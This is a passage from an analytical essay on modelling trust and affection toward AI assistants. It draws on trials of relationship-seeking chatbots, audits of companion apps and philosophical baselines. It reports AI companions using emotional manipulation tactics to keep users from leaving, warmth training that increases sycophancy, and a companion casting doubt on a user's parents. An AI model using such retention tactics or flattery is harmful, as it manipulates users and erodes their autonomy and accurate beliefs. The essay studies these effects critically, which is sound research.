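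After every conversation, people rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. On Fridays, they also reported whether they felt connected to the AI, whether it really understood them, and how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. The researchers used the last answer as their measure of separation distress.

### Missing it more, enjoying it less

The table compares people who used relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) with people who used relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) in the month-long trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

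| Measure | Effect of relationship-seeking | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | about +11 at first | advantage shrank to about 4 |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 on average | fell |
| Separation distress | +6.04 on average | rose |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 on average | no clear trend after the first week |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 at the end | not measured weekly |

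Over time, people found the relationship-seeking models less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging, so the gap between them narrowed. A single session had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship a month later, so changing that intention seems to take repeated contact.

Kirk and colleagues interpret the pattern using a distinction from addiction research between *liking*, the pleasure of an experience, and *wanting*, the motivation to seek it out. The two usually go together, but in dependence wanting can persist or grow as liking fades. The researchers measured liking by the daily ratings and wanting by separation distress, and estimated a trend in each for every participant:

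- Liking and wanting both rose in 45.2% of people.
- Both fell in 18.1%.
- Liking rose and wanting fell in 13.8%.
- Liking fell and wanting rose in 23.0%, which the researchers call a dependency profile.

Liking fell while wanting rose in 23.0% of people, which is less alarming than it sounds. Liking fell in about 41% of people and wanting rose in about 68%, so about 28% would have shown both changes by chance if the two trends were unrelated. Liking and wanting therefore moved in the same direction more often than chance would predict. The classification also counts any rise or fall, however small.

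The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more developed the dependency profile. The increase was one in every 11 when people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking model were compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. The researchers tested only for an increase. In an ordinary two-sided test, the first result would be right at the usual threshold for significance, and the second would pass easily.

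Sadness on a Friday is also an imperfect measure of wanting, because someone can be sad that a pleasant week is over without feeling any urge to reopen the app. The end of the whole study may have raised the answers a little in the last week.

To measure attachment without relying on self-report, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would be shut down. Participants could either say goodbye to the AI, which took unpaid time, or finish immediately. After a month of conversations, 43.9% said goodbye, compared with 28.0% after a single session. Those who said goodbye also reported more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 points compared with 35.9).

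People may say goodbye to an AI out of politeness. Goodbyes were fairly common even with the most relationship-avoiding model (λ = −1), and on average relationship-seeking made no significant difference to the rate. Of those who said goodbye at λ = −1, 15.8% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% at other settings. Treating every goodbye as a sign of affection would therefore misread some of these people.

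### The strongest effects came at a moderate dose

Attachment, engagement and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. People felt less liking for, and less attachment to, the most relationship-seeking model, perhaps because they found displays of emotion from a machine off-putting.

These results complicate any rule that limits how warm an AI may be. If a developer halved the warmth of a companion at λ = 1 as a precaution, attachment would, on these results, go up. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025. They found that relationship-seeking had increased over time and that recent models average about 0.3, so a small further increase would bring them closer to the peak. A model of affection therefore needs a curve linking the AI's behaviour to the person's response, because a straight line would lead to the wrong advice on one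 side of the peak.

The steering vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. On tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the model's score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Retraining five models to sound warmer had a similar side effect, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026). The warm versions made 10 to 30% more mistakes on important topics and were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Versions retrained to sound colder were as accurate as the originals.

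Some of the apparent response to warmth in the trials may be a response to agreement. If Ines grows fond of an assistant that asks after her father and also praises every car she picks, the trials can't show whether the questions or the praise caused her fondness. Separating the two effects would require varying agreement while holding warmth fixed.

### Whether emotional conversations did harm

Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health over the month. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into a score for each. The difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health. People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but this benefit faded over the sessions.

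The topic of conversation made a small difference, and whether it counts as harm depends on the comparison.

| Comparison | Difference in emotional health | Did chance assign people to the two groups? |
|---|---|---|
| A month of emotional talk against a month of political talk | −0.06 standard deviations | Yes |
| A month of emotional talk against a single emotional session | +0.01, not significant | No |
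| A month of political talk against a single political session | +0.09 | No |

In the first row, the emotional group did slightly worse than the political group. The difference of 0.06 would put the average person in the emotional group at about the 48th percentile of the political group. The second row suggests that a month of emotional talk did nothing, and the third that arguing about politics helped. Kirk and colleagues conclude that emotional conversations may carry an opportunity cost, meaning that people missed a benefit they could have had from talking about something else.

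That conclusion relies on the last two rows, which are weaker evidence. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool and adjusted for their starting scores, but people who agree to four weeks of daily sessions may differ from people who agree to one. The published interval for the political benefit, 0.08 to 0.25, is also oddly lopsided around the estimate of 0.09, so one of those numbers may be a misprint. If the political benefit is not real, mild harm from emotional talk could explain the randomized difference. The choice of what to compare a relationship with affects every model that uses a baseline.

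### Why people stay after saying goodbye

The participants in Kirk's trials were paid to come back, so their attendance is weak evidence of why anyone stays by choice. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the moment when a user tries to leave. They first measured how often users say goodbye, and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chatbot data, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

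They then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with a companion, then the researchers sent a stock farewell and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or hinting at something the user would miss by leaving. The share of replies that used such a tactic was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and zero for the wellness app Flourish.

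The headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the rate to 31%. The paper describes the farewells as real, but no human user wrote any of the messages. The audit shows what the apps do after a short, friendly chat with a stranger, and their replies might differ after months of conversation.

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 Americans talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five messages based on the audit. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

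| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further seconds | Further words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

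The researchers describe the largest effect as an increase of up to 14 times. Going by the averages, people sent nearly 16 times as many messages after the "one more thing" reply as after a plain goodbye, but stayed only about six times as long. These multiples are large mainly because hardly anyone writes back after a plain goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective reply gained Jessie about three messages and 80 seconds.

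Participants also reported how they felt just after Jessie's reply, and the researchers tested which feelings could account for the extra engagement:

- *Curiosity* helped explain all three measures after the "one more thing" reply.
- *Anger* helped explain the extra messages and words after every tactic, but not the extra time. Angry people wrote back to object, then left.
- *Guilt* explained nothing. Guilt usually needs a relationship, though, and these people had known Jessie for 15 minutes.
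- *Enjoyment* explained nothing either.

The replies were randomly assigned but people's feelings about them were not, so these results are weaker evidence than the effect on engagement itself. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the finding about curiosity and enjoyment. After a 15-minute chat, the "one more thing" reply raised average curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The results were similar after a five-minute chat, so the tactic didn't depend on the longer conversation.

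Curiosity and enjoyment were closely correlated across individuals (0.74). A modeller with only survey data might reasonably have merged them into one variable, and then predicted that a message that increased curiosity would also increase enjoyment. But two states that are correlated across people can still respond differently to the same message. The same caution applies to the survey by De Duro and colleagues, in which closeness and reliance had a similar correlation.

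The researchers read 250 conversations with Jessie that had continued after one of the five tactics. In about three quarters, the person said again that they wanted to leave. In 43% they were polite about it, and one participant assured Jessie that it had been "more than enough". An engagement log would record all 250 conversations as continued use.

Some farewell replies that keep people talking for longer also make them want to quit the app. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewell exchanges and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average was 46 for a neutral reply and 70 for one in which the companion said it needed the user. The "one more thing" reply scored 43, which is not significantly different from neutral, although people did recognize it as more manipulative. Whether these replies count as manipulation in a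 stricter sense depends on the definition.

### Longer and closer relationships

A month with an assigned chatbot is short compared with the relationships some people have with companion apps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research on two changes to familiar AIs, Replika's removal of erotic roleplay and OpenAI's switch to GPT-5. Updates that disrupted the AI's perceived identity caused separation distress, not just disappointment. Active Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and only a pet ranked higher. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, also reports that some users grieve when a companion's personality is updated. The app was still there in these cases, so people missed a particular character, which fits the idea of a relational state.

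Psychologists disagree about whether to call people's bonds with an AI attachment. An article from Harvard lists four signs of attachment: keeping close to someone, distress when they are gone, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to face the world. It reports De Freitas's view that users of AI companions show all four. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies which concluded that the evidence does not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Kirk's trials can't settle the disagreement because they measured distress at separation and the wish to talk problems over with the AI, but not whether the relationship made people more secure elsewhere. Modelling each sign as a separate variable is safer than assuming that they all occur together.

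The signs do not always change as they did in Kirk's trials. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up an earlier experiment in which 89 people used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for social and emotional conversations over five weeks. Attachment and perceived empathy increased, while self-reported dependence did not. In Kirk's trials, people felt less understood as the weeks went by. The products, questions and sample sizes all differed, so it is hard to say why the results did too. But a model in which people feel less understood over time would not fit the five-week experiment.

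A year later, Suh and colleagues asked 114 people from that study about problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and gets in the way of the rest of life. People who had earlier reported stronger motives for using AI had more problems, and this was linked more closely to using AI for emotional purposes than to how often they used it. Part of that link may be built into the questions, because the scale for problematic use counts turning to the AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness. Even so, frequency of use, which is the easiest measure for a company to log, was less informative than emotional use.

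Relationships with an AI can also change how people feel about turning to each other. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%, while neither changed much among those assigned non-personal topics. These are stated preferences, and people may not act on them. Still, someone could stop confiding in their friends without liking the AI any more or less, and a variable that measured only their feelings about the AI would not capture this.

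### The variables a model would need

In the earlier calculation about Ines, affection was one number, the value she got from contact itself, and it rose with every warm message. The trials suggest that one number is not enough. Relationship-seeking raised both separation distress and felt understanding, but over the weeks distress rose while understanding fell. A single variable with fixed effects on the two cannot explain both results, because it would have to move them in the same direction every time or in opposite directions every time.

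If the only goal is to reproduce the trends in Kirk's trials, a model with two variables, fondness and novelty, is enough. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that fondness grows from 0.2 to 0.4 over the month while novelty falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If distress depends on fondness alone, it rises. If enjoyment and felt understanding depend on the sum of the two, they fall from 0.7 to 0.6.

Felt understanding is still worth keeping separate, partly because it rose in the five-week experiment, so it doesn't always fade as novelty does. It is also partly a belief, which can be false. Among people whose chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, those with relationship-seeking models still judged it more personalized, by 13.2 points. An assistant could correct that mistake by telling Ines what it has stored about her, and the calibration repair proposed for trust would apply.

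Liking and wanting need to be separate because they can have opposite implications for a person's welfare while having the same effect on use. Suppose that an evening chat is worth L to Ines, that an evening without one costs her W in distress, and that the best other thing she could do is worth 0.8 before subtracting that distress. Whether she opens the app then depends on L + W. Here are two assistants that she might have spent a month with, using a logit model with β at 5:

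| | Liking (L) | Wanting (W) | Chance she opens the app | Value of an evening with the chat | Value of an evening without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.4 | 0.2 | 27% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| After a month with the first assistant | 0.8 | 0.2 | 73% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| After a month with the second assistant | 0.2 | 0.8 | 73% | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The first assistant has become better company, while the second has left Ines worse off whether or not she opens the app, yet their usage figures are identical. More usage data wouldn't distinguish them, because whether she opens the app depends on the sum of her enjoyment of a chat and her discomfort without one. A developer would have to ask Ines how much she enjoyed a chat and find out how she felt on a day when the app was down.

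In the farewell experiments, Jessie's "one more thing" made people stay without making them enjoy the conversation more, and it worked after five minutes. A model therefore needs a short-lived variable, separate from affection, for whatever is keeping the person there at that moment, such as curiosity, annoyance or politeness. Without it, the extra minutes would look like affection.

At a minimum, then, a model of affection for an AI should track these four states:

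| Variable | What it represents | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Enjoyment of contact | Ratings after each conversation |
| Wanting | The pull towards contact, and distress without it | Reports during a break or an outage |
| Felt understanding | The belief that the AI knows and understands the person | Questions, checked where possible against what the AI has stored |
| Momentary pull | Whatever delays leaving this conversation | What people do and write after saying goodbye |

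A modeller would also need a fifth variable, the person's willingness to turn to other people, to judge whether an AI is crowding out other relationships. The modeller has to measure wellbeing separately, because relationship-seeking changed liking, wanting and felt understanding but had no detectable effect on emotional health.

The DR-MDP can represent this because θ can contain any number of variables, but the scores have to change too. In the earlier example, three bids for affection earn 4 points of real-time reward and plain help earns 3. If the third bid pleases Ines less and earns 1 point instead of 3, the total falls to 2, below plain help. Her distress at silence could grow in the meantime without affecting either total, because neither policy includes silence.

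Measuring wanting will be the hardest part. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing scales for AI dependence did not match young adults' own reports of being dependent. Even a perfect measure would not show that wanting more and liking less is a bad sign. Many good marriages become less exciting while each partner comes to miss the other more. A penalty on any gap between wanting and liking would apply to those marriages as well as to the second assistant. Designers would therefore also need to know what the person gets from the relationship besides pleasure.

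## What to compare a relationship with

Whether an AI has changed someone too much depends on what would have happened otherwise. The recommender models use three baselines: the person's preferences stay where they started, they drift as they would under a random recommender, or the AI does nothing. None of these is a sensible baseline for a relationship. A good standard for trust is how reliable the assistant is and whether that reliability produced the trust. Affection has no comparable standard, so designers have to look at the beliefs behind it and its effect on the person's life.

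Nobody seems to have published a baseline for trust or affection in these models, even since 2025. The calculations about Ines again use illustrative numbers.

### Where the person started

Carroll and colleagues called initial preferences a "very crude" choice of safe shift, and said that nobody would want a system that actively tried to keep users' preferences static. Keeping trust static would be worse. Ines has lost little if she still likes the same cars after a year, but if she trusts an assistant no more after a year of good work than she did on the first evening, she has ignored a year of evidence. With her initial trust as the baseline, all the trust the assistant has earned since then would count as suspect.

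There may be no state to record before first contact, so the designer has to fill in a number, and that choice can decide the verdict. Suppose Ines's trust in the assistant is 0.6 after a month. It has risen by 0.6 if the baseline is zero, but by only 0.1 if the baseline is her general propensity to trust, say 0.5. If she would otherwise have asked a broker whom she trusts at 0.7, the assistant has left her less trusting than she would have been.

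Designers also have to decide when the relationship starts. If a company reset the starting point with every software update, each user's state on that day would become the standard. Someone who was already attached by then would count as unchanged for as long as they stayed attached, and an assistant would be penalized for helping them see more of their friends. This is the same "reward lock-in" as in the DR-MDP examples.

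### A partner who speaks at random

The random recommender stands in for what Carroll and colleagues call an "omniscient" user, an ideal user who can look through everything and choose freely. Nobody can collect data from such a person, but random slates at least aren't optimized for any goal, and they still let the user choose among ordinary videos that other people made.

In a conversation, the relationship consists of the AI's replies. If Ines asks about the mileage and gets a reply drawn at random, she is dealing with a broken assistant, or with a cruel one if the random replies are fluent but tender one evening and contemptuous the next. She would be right to distrust either, but her distrust would not show how she would feel with no assistant.

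Instead of randomizing the reply, a researcher could randomly assign each person one of the assistants on the market. That would show whether this assistant affects people differently from its competitors, but it would not detect a problem they all share.

The ideal applies to trust better than the approximation does. An omniscient Ines would know how often the assistant gets loan calculations right, so her trust would be calibrated. It is less clear how much affection she would feel for it. She would know whether anything lay behind the question about her father, but she might be fond of the assistant anyway.

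### An AI that does nothing

Under the inaction policy the relationship never forms, so every relationship counts as influence. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as an improvement over the system not existing, but the formula compares a policy with a system that exists and stays silent. The difference hardly matters for a recommender but is large for a companion, because someone whose companion stops answering has lost it, while someone who never had one misses nothing. The same ambiguity explains why the test allowed one in three bids for affection when inaction meant silence, and none when it meant plain help.

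*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which people mourned or protested when a product or its support ended. Owners of Sony's AIBO robot dogs held mourning ceremonies in Japan after repair services ended. When Electronic Arts shut down its game Pet Society in 2013, people who still looked after virtual pets in it protested online. Some ChatGPT users mourned GPT-4o when OpenAI removed it from the main interface. These are reports of individual cases, and the paper presents most of its claims about causes as hypotheses to test. But they show that withdrawing a product is not neutral for all its users.

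This is a problem for constrained real-time reward, which allows only policies under which the person's states develop as they would if the AI did nothing. Suppose that Ines is attached, and that silence would cause her distress of 0.8 in the first week, 0.5 in the second, 0.2 in the third and none after that. An assistant that carries on as usual and keeps her distress at 0.1 violates the constraint, and so does one that helps her cut down gradually. To satisfy it, the assistant would have to cause her the same three weeks of distress as silence would. Natural-shift reward would let the assistant carry on, but it would score each reply as a grieving Ines would.

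A human relationship has an ordinary course and can end in death, distance, a quarrel or a change of priorities, but an AI companion can go on indefinitely. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who realized that the companion's existence depended on their conversations and then avoided it for about a day, unable to work out how to make sure it would be all right without them. The makers of Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized virtual pets of the 1990s, tried two endings. Neglected pets died, which upset children, while some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and moved out. Knox and colleagues suggest that companions could similarly become more independent or reach the end of a story, though they expect some users to object vehemently to any built-in death.

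Leaving may not return the user to where they began either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that a companion that acts distressed draws on its user's urge to look after others as well as their need for closeness, which makes leaving hard for two reasons. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* came to feel that the companion's sense of time consisted almost entirely of their conversations. A model that counted only what this person would miss would underestimate their reasons to stay.

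Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction is hard to define in practice, but defend it as a tool for analysis. Where it is especially hard to define, they see a reason for more caution. This is a good defence of the definition. Asking whether Ines would be fond of the assistant if it had never spoken to her correctly identifies where her fondness came from, without implying that it is bad. Problems begin when an objective forbids any difference from inaction or treats silence as the standard to beat. Designers can use inaction to trace causes and something else to judge them.

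Knox and colleagues judge harm against two alternatives, a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. A companion harms someone if he is worse off with it than in at least one of these worlds. Suppose a lonely man's wellbeing would be 50 without a companion, is 60 with the one he has, and would be 65 with a better one. He is 10 points better off than with no companion but 5 points worse off than with the better one, so by this standard his companion harms him, although he would be right to prefer it to nothing.

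The second comparison is useful because a company can't excuse jealous messages by pointing out that its users are less lonely than before. But the result depends on how good the alternative design is assumed to be. Knox and colleagues consider only realistic alternatives and substantial harms, and they don't count a failure to benefit someone as a harm. That distinction is hard to maintain here, since the man's missing 5 points could be described as a harm or as a failure to benefit him. To use the comparison, designers need to say what "better designed" means for trust and for affection.

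### Trust the assistant deserves

Calibration compares Ines's trust with the assistant's success rate, so it doesn't require working out what would have happened otherwise. A developer needs to know how often the assistant succeeds at each kind of job and how likely Ines thinks it is to succeed. Loan calculations are ideal for this because there are plenty of them and each is either right or wrong. A rise in trust from nothing to 95% is no cause for suspicion if the assistant is right 95% of the time.

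Calibrated trust can still be a coincidence, as when the 95% reliable assistant won Ines over with a faked customer review. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) offers a standard that also depends on the cause of the trust. It defines trusting an AI as believing that it will keep to a particular contract, such as getting loan sums right, and accepting the risk that it won't. The trust is *warranted* if the AI's ability to keep the contract caused it. The paper's example of unwarranted trust is trust that comes from a polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together. But if someone made the model worse and left the interface alone, this trust would not change.

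That suggests an experiment, which Jacovi and colleagues set out in three steps: measure trust, change how well the AI performs, and measure trust again. The amount by which trust moves indicates how much of it is warranted. Here is how it might turn out if a developer cut the assistant's success rate from 80% to 50% and let Ines see the results:

| What her trust comes from | Trust before | Trust after | Calibrated before the cut? | Warranted? |
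|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the sums | 80% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| A polished app | 80% | 80% | Yes | No |
| Checking the sums, but marking generously | 95% | 65% | No | Yes |

Jacovi and colleagues mention that some writers use "calibrated" to mean warranted trust, but the second and third rows show that a person can have either without the other. A designer who wants Ines to be right, and to stay right when the assistant changes, needs trust that is both calibrated and warranted.

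The experiment can also mislead. If Ines relies on an independent audit from last year, her trust would stay at 80% after the cut because no new audit has come out, even though a good record had caused that trust. So the test has to run long enough that bad news could reach her. She must also have something at stake, since Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust arises only if the person perceives a risk. Using real loans would mean harming people to measure their trust, and the same objection applies to robots that fail on purpose. A developer could instead use old loan applications with known answers and pay participants for good decisions.

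Defining trust in terms of a contract helps a little with goodwill, which has no success rate to measure. The contract might require the assistant to rank lenders without regard to which of them pays its developer. An experimenter could then introduce a commission and see whether people's trust in the assistant's impartiality falls. If people can't tell the difference, their trust didn't depend on whether the assistant was impartial. But a contract covers only the parts of goodwill that someone can write down, and Baier's point was that trusting someone means leaving a good deal to their discretion.

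Calibration is also a harsh way to judge a single message, since the true warning about the mileage left Ines overconfident about loans. It would be fairer to compare her trust with the 86% that her evidence supported. If the assistant had added flattery and her trust had reached 95%, it would be responsible for the extra 9 points. An assistant could exploit this standard by showing only its best work, so developers would still need to check whether people's trust ends up calibrated.

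### A neutral version of the same assistant

A developer can find out what an assistant's warmth does by comparing the assistant with a neutral version that is otherwise identical. The baseline is the trust and affection that people develop with the neutral version over the same period. This takes a randomized trial, because no one can go through the same period once with each version.

The month-long trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* is close to the ideal case because everyone talked to the same underlying model at one of five settings. People rated the relationship-seeking versions only 0.22 points out of 100 more helpful than the relationship-avoiding ones, which could easily be chance, so perceived helpfulness doesn't explain the extra attachment. Comparing either version with no conversation at all could not have shown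 this.

The same trial suggests how the method could work for trust. Relationship-seeking raised people's reliance on the AI, which included acting on its advice, by 2.7 points. If a warmer manner makes people rely more on advice that is no better, the extra reliance is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues change the assistant's ability and check whether trust changes with it. A developer with a neutral version can instead change the manner and keep ability the same, in which case trust should not change.

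The hard part is deciding what neutral means. The middle setting in Kirk's trial, λ = 0, is how the underlying model behaved when its developers released it, and they might have made it warm or cold. What counts as normal also changes, since relationship-seeking rose by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale among the 100 models that the researchers scored. If a company compares each release only with the one before and allows λ to increase by at most 0.1, five releases could take its assistant from 0 to 0.5, where attachment peaked in the trial, and every one of them would pass. The company can't call the coldest setting neutral either, because some people felt worse after saying goodbye to that version.

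A neutral version also has to be available from the start, because moving someone from a warm assistant they already love to a neutral one would repeat what happened to the people who mourned GPT-4o.

### What the role allows

How warm an assistant should normally be depends on what it is for. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says they are lonely and depressed and have no one to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss their personal life and recommends looking for help elsewhere. This might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor, but it looks like a malfunction in a mental-health screener.

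They distinguish four functions that a relationship can serve. *Care* means helping someone because they need it, without expecting anything in return. *Transaction* means keeping benefits roughly even. *Hierarchy* gives one party authority over the other, and *mating* covers sexual partnership. Every kind of relationship calls for some of these functions and discourages others. Close friends, for example, are supposed to care for each other without tracking who owes what. A boss and an employee are supposed to make sure each gets a fair return, and they are not supposed to flirt.

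This baseline would compare Ines's trust and affection with what a good adviser, tutor or friend would inspire. The data would come from asking people what they expect of each role. In an American sample, Earp and several of the same colleagues found that such expectations predicted moral judgments of behaviour in different relationships better than kinship or social closeness did.

Tutoring is a strong example of this approach. A pupil may grow fond of a tutor and trust her completely about fractions, and nobody would think the tutor had done anything wrong. A tutor who asks the pupil to comfort her has overstepped her role, even if the pupil ends up exactly as fond of her. We can use such norms to judge how an AI brings a state about, which we can't do with a distance. They also help us identify which contracts matter for trust. For example, we expect a financial adviser to disclose a commission,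 but we take it for granted that a car salesman earns one.

Earp and colleagues stress that their model describes what people expect and doesn't show that the expectations are good ones. For example, jealousy would fit the role of "possessive boyfriend", a character that Knox and colleagues found on Character.AI. Norms for human relationships can also fail when one party is an AI. Romantic partners owe each other care, so a user who applied that norm to an AI companion would feel obliged to comfort it whenever it claimed to be sad. Earp and colleagues also call relationships with AI "layered", because a company controls the AI and shapes what happens. The company profits when the user talks to the AI for longer, and few friendships involve a third party with that interest.

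Often it isn't clear what the role is. In Kirk's month-long trial, most participants who had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year had used a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT. Ines's assistant was a tool for comparing cars until it asked about her father. If the developer assigns the role, it can choose a label that excuses a lot. If the user assigns it, the AI's own behaviour may have suggested it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that, of the kinds of emotional overreliance, seeing the AI as a genuine companion most often occurred alongside relational harm. Some participants were upset because the AI did not give them the attention or care they expected from a companion. This doesn't show that the belief caused the harm, but it suggests that a role an AI can imitate without fulfilling is a poor standard.

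### What the person agrees to

Ines could set the standard herself. Before she starts, she might say that she wants help with cars and doesn't want a friend. A designer could learn this by asking one question, and if she gives the same answer a year later, the baseline is about as clear as it could be.

People change their minds, though. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whichever instruction the assistant follows, it overrides the other. People may also not know what they are refusing when they turn down a relationship. The widower who wanted to be left alone would have turned down the conversations he now looks forward to.

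Kanwal and Tran put the judgement at the end instead, in a condition they call reflective endorsement. Write τ for everything that happened and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end. A policy is acceptable if

D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε

where ε is a tolerance set in advance. D_refl is high if the person, judging by θ_T, would prefer some readily available change to what happened. The words "readily available" keep the comparison realistic. Ines would compare her month with one in which the assistant left her father out of it, and not with a perfect month. But an assistant could still lower D_refl by making her fonder.

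Kirk and colleagues want systems that help people recognize patterns in a relationship that they would not endorse if they knew about them. That suggests telling Ines what happened before asking whether she approves of the friendship. Suppose the question about her father came from training that rewarded long conversations. If she stops approving once she learns this, the developer has strong evidence that something was wrong. If she still approves, that is weaker evidence that nothing was wrong, because her fondness may affect how she takes the news.

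No one can ask Ines what she would think if she had thought everything through. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the states of mind people aspire to may be unreachable, and the DR-MDP does not include them. A developer could ask people before they start and again after disclosure, then look more closely at cases where their answers conflict. Alice and the widower are both such cases, and they may deserve different treatment.

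### Effects on the rest of a person's life

A designer could also leave affection alone and ask how the person is doing. Kirk and colleagues suggest three standards drawn from a psychological theory of basic needs:

- *Competence* is the experience of mastering things.
- *Autonomy* is making choices that are authentically one's own.
- *Relatedness* is feeling connected to others.

By these standards, it doesn't matter how fond Ines is of the assistant as long as she still makes up her own mind, rings her father, and can handle her own affairs. Checking this requires repeated questionnaires, some record of her other relationships, and a comparison group.

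Effects on a person's other relationships need to be measured separately. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had parents who did not support her going to a concert. Her AI companion told her they might not understand how precious that kind of emotional fulfilment was to her. One such remark is unlikely to show up in a score for depression or loneliness, but a year of them might change what she tells her parents.

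However, it can be hard to judge whether an effect is good or bad. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* talked to a companion about difficulties in a romantic relationship. The companion repeatedly attributed their experiences to their own emotional patterns and urged them to change. That upset the participant, but a good friend might sometimes say the same. Similarly, an assistant is right to encourage a woman to leave a violent husband, even though she loses a relationship and may feel worse for months.

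People can also do well while believing something false. A man who wrongly thinks his companion loves him might score highly on every wellbeing questionnaire, and Knox and colleagues list deception as a harm separate from lower wellbeing. When the concern is trust, wellbeing usually changes too slowly to be a useful measure, since an error in a loan may not hurt Ines for years. Wellbeing also needs its own baseline, because emotional conversations in the trial looked harmful by one comparison and harmless by another.

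### Whether affection can have a correct level

To say that Ines is too fond of the assistant, we need to know what her fondness should match. Philosophers disagree about whether love has to match anything.

Niko Kolodny argues in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) that love is a response to reasons, and that the relationship provides them. A mother has reason to love her son because he is her son, whether or not he is cleverer than the boy next door. This would explain why people don't exchange their friends for wittier ones. It also means love can be a mistake, either because the relationship isn't what the person thinks it is or because it isn't a kind worth valuing.

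Harry Frankfurt argues in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) that his children are valuable to him because he loves them, and that he doesn't love them because he has noticed their value. On this view, love gives people reasons to look after what they love, but they don't need a reason to start loving it.

If Kolodny is right, the baseline is the affection that the actual relationship gives Ines reason to feel. Part of their history is real, since the assistant did find the false mileage, but it may not amount to a friendship. If friends have to care about each other and the assistant doesn't care about her, she may have reason to value it as a dependable source of help, but not as a friend. To apply this standard, a designer would need to record their interactions and know what caused the assistant's displays of concern.

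An AI can manufacture the shared history that Kolodny's view relies on. An AI companion that has talked to someone every night for a year has given them a long shared past, and perhaps the reasons that come with it. Kolodny can answer that the past has to belong to a relationship worth valuing. But then the designer must decide which relationships with an AI qualify, and that leads back to roles and effects.

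If Frankfurt is right, there is no correct amount of affection, so it makes no sense to measure how far someone is from it. That doesn't make every attachment acceptable. Ines cares about her father too, and Frankfurt puts great weight on whether a person is wholehearted about what they love or divided against themselves. His view therefore favours asking what she endorses and what she loses through the affection. Its weakness as a guide for designers is that an AI that made someone love it would also have given them reasons to keep it. One could still blame the company for using deceit to win that love, but this would be an objection to the company's conduct and not to the person's love.

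Both philosophers are writing about love, and milder fondness may need less justification. Even so, neither view gives a number to compare Ines's fondness with. On Kolodny's view, false beliefs can make affection misplaced, and a designer who accepts this view should correct those beliefs. Neither view supports a penalty on the size of the affection.

| Baseline | For trust | For affection |
|---|---|---|
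| Initial state | Treats earned trust as suspect; there may be nothing to record | Same problem, and resetting it can lock in an attachment |
| Random partner | Shows how people react to an unreliable partner | Shows how people react to an erratic one |
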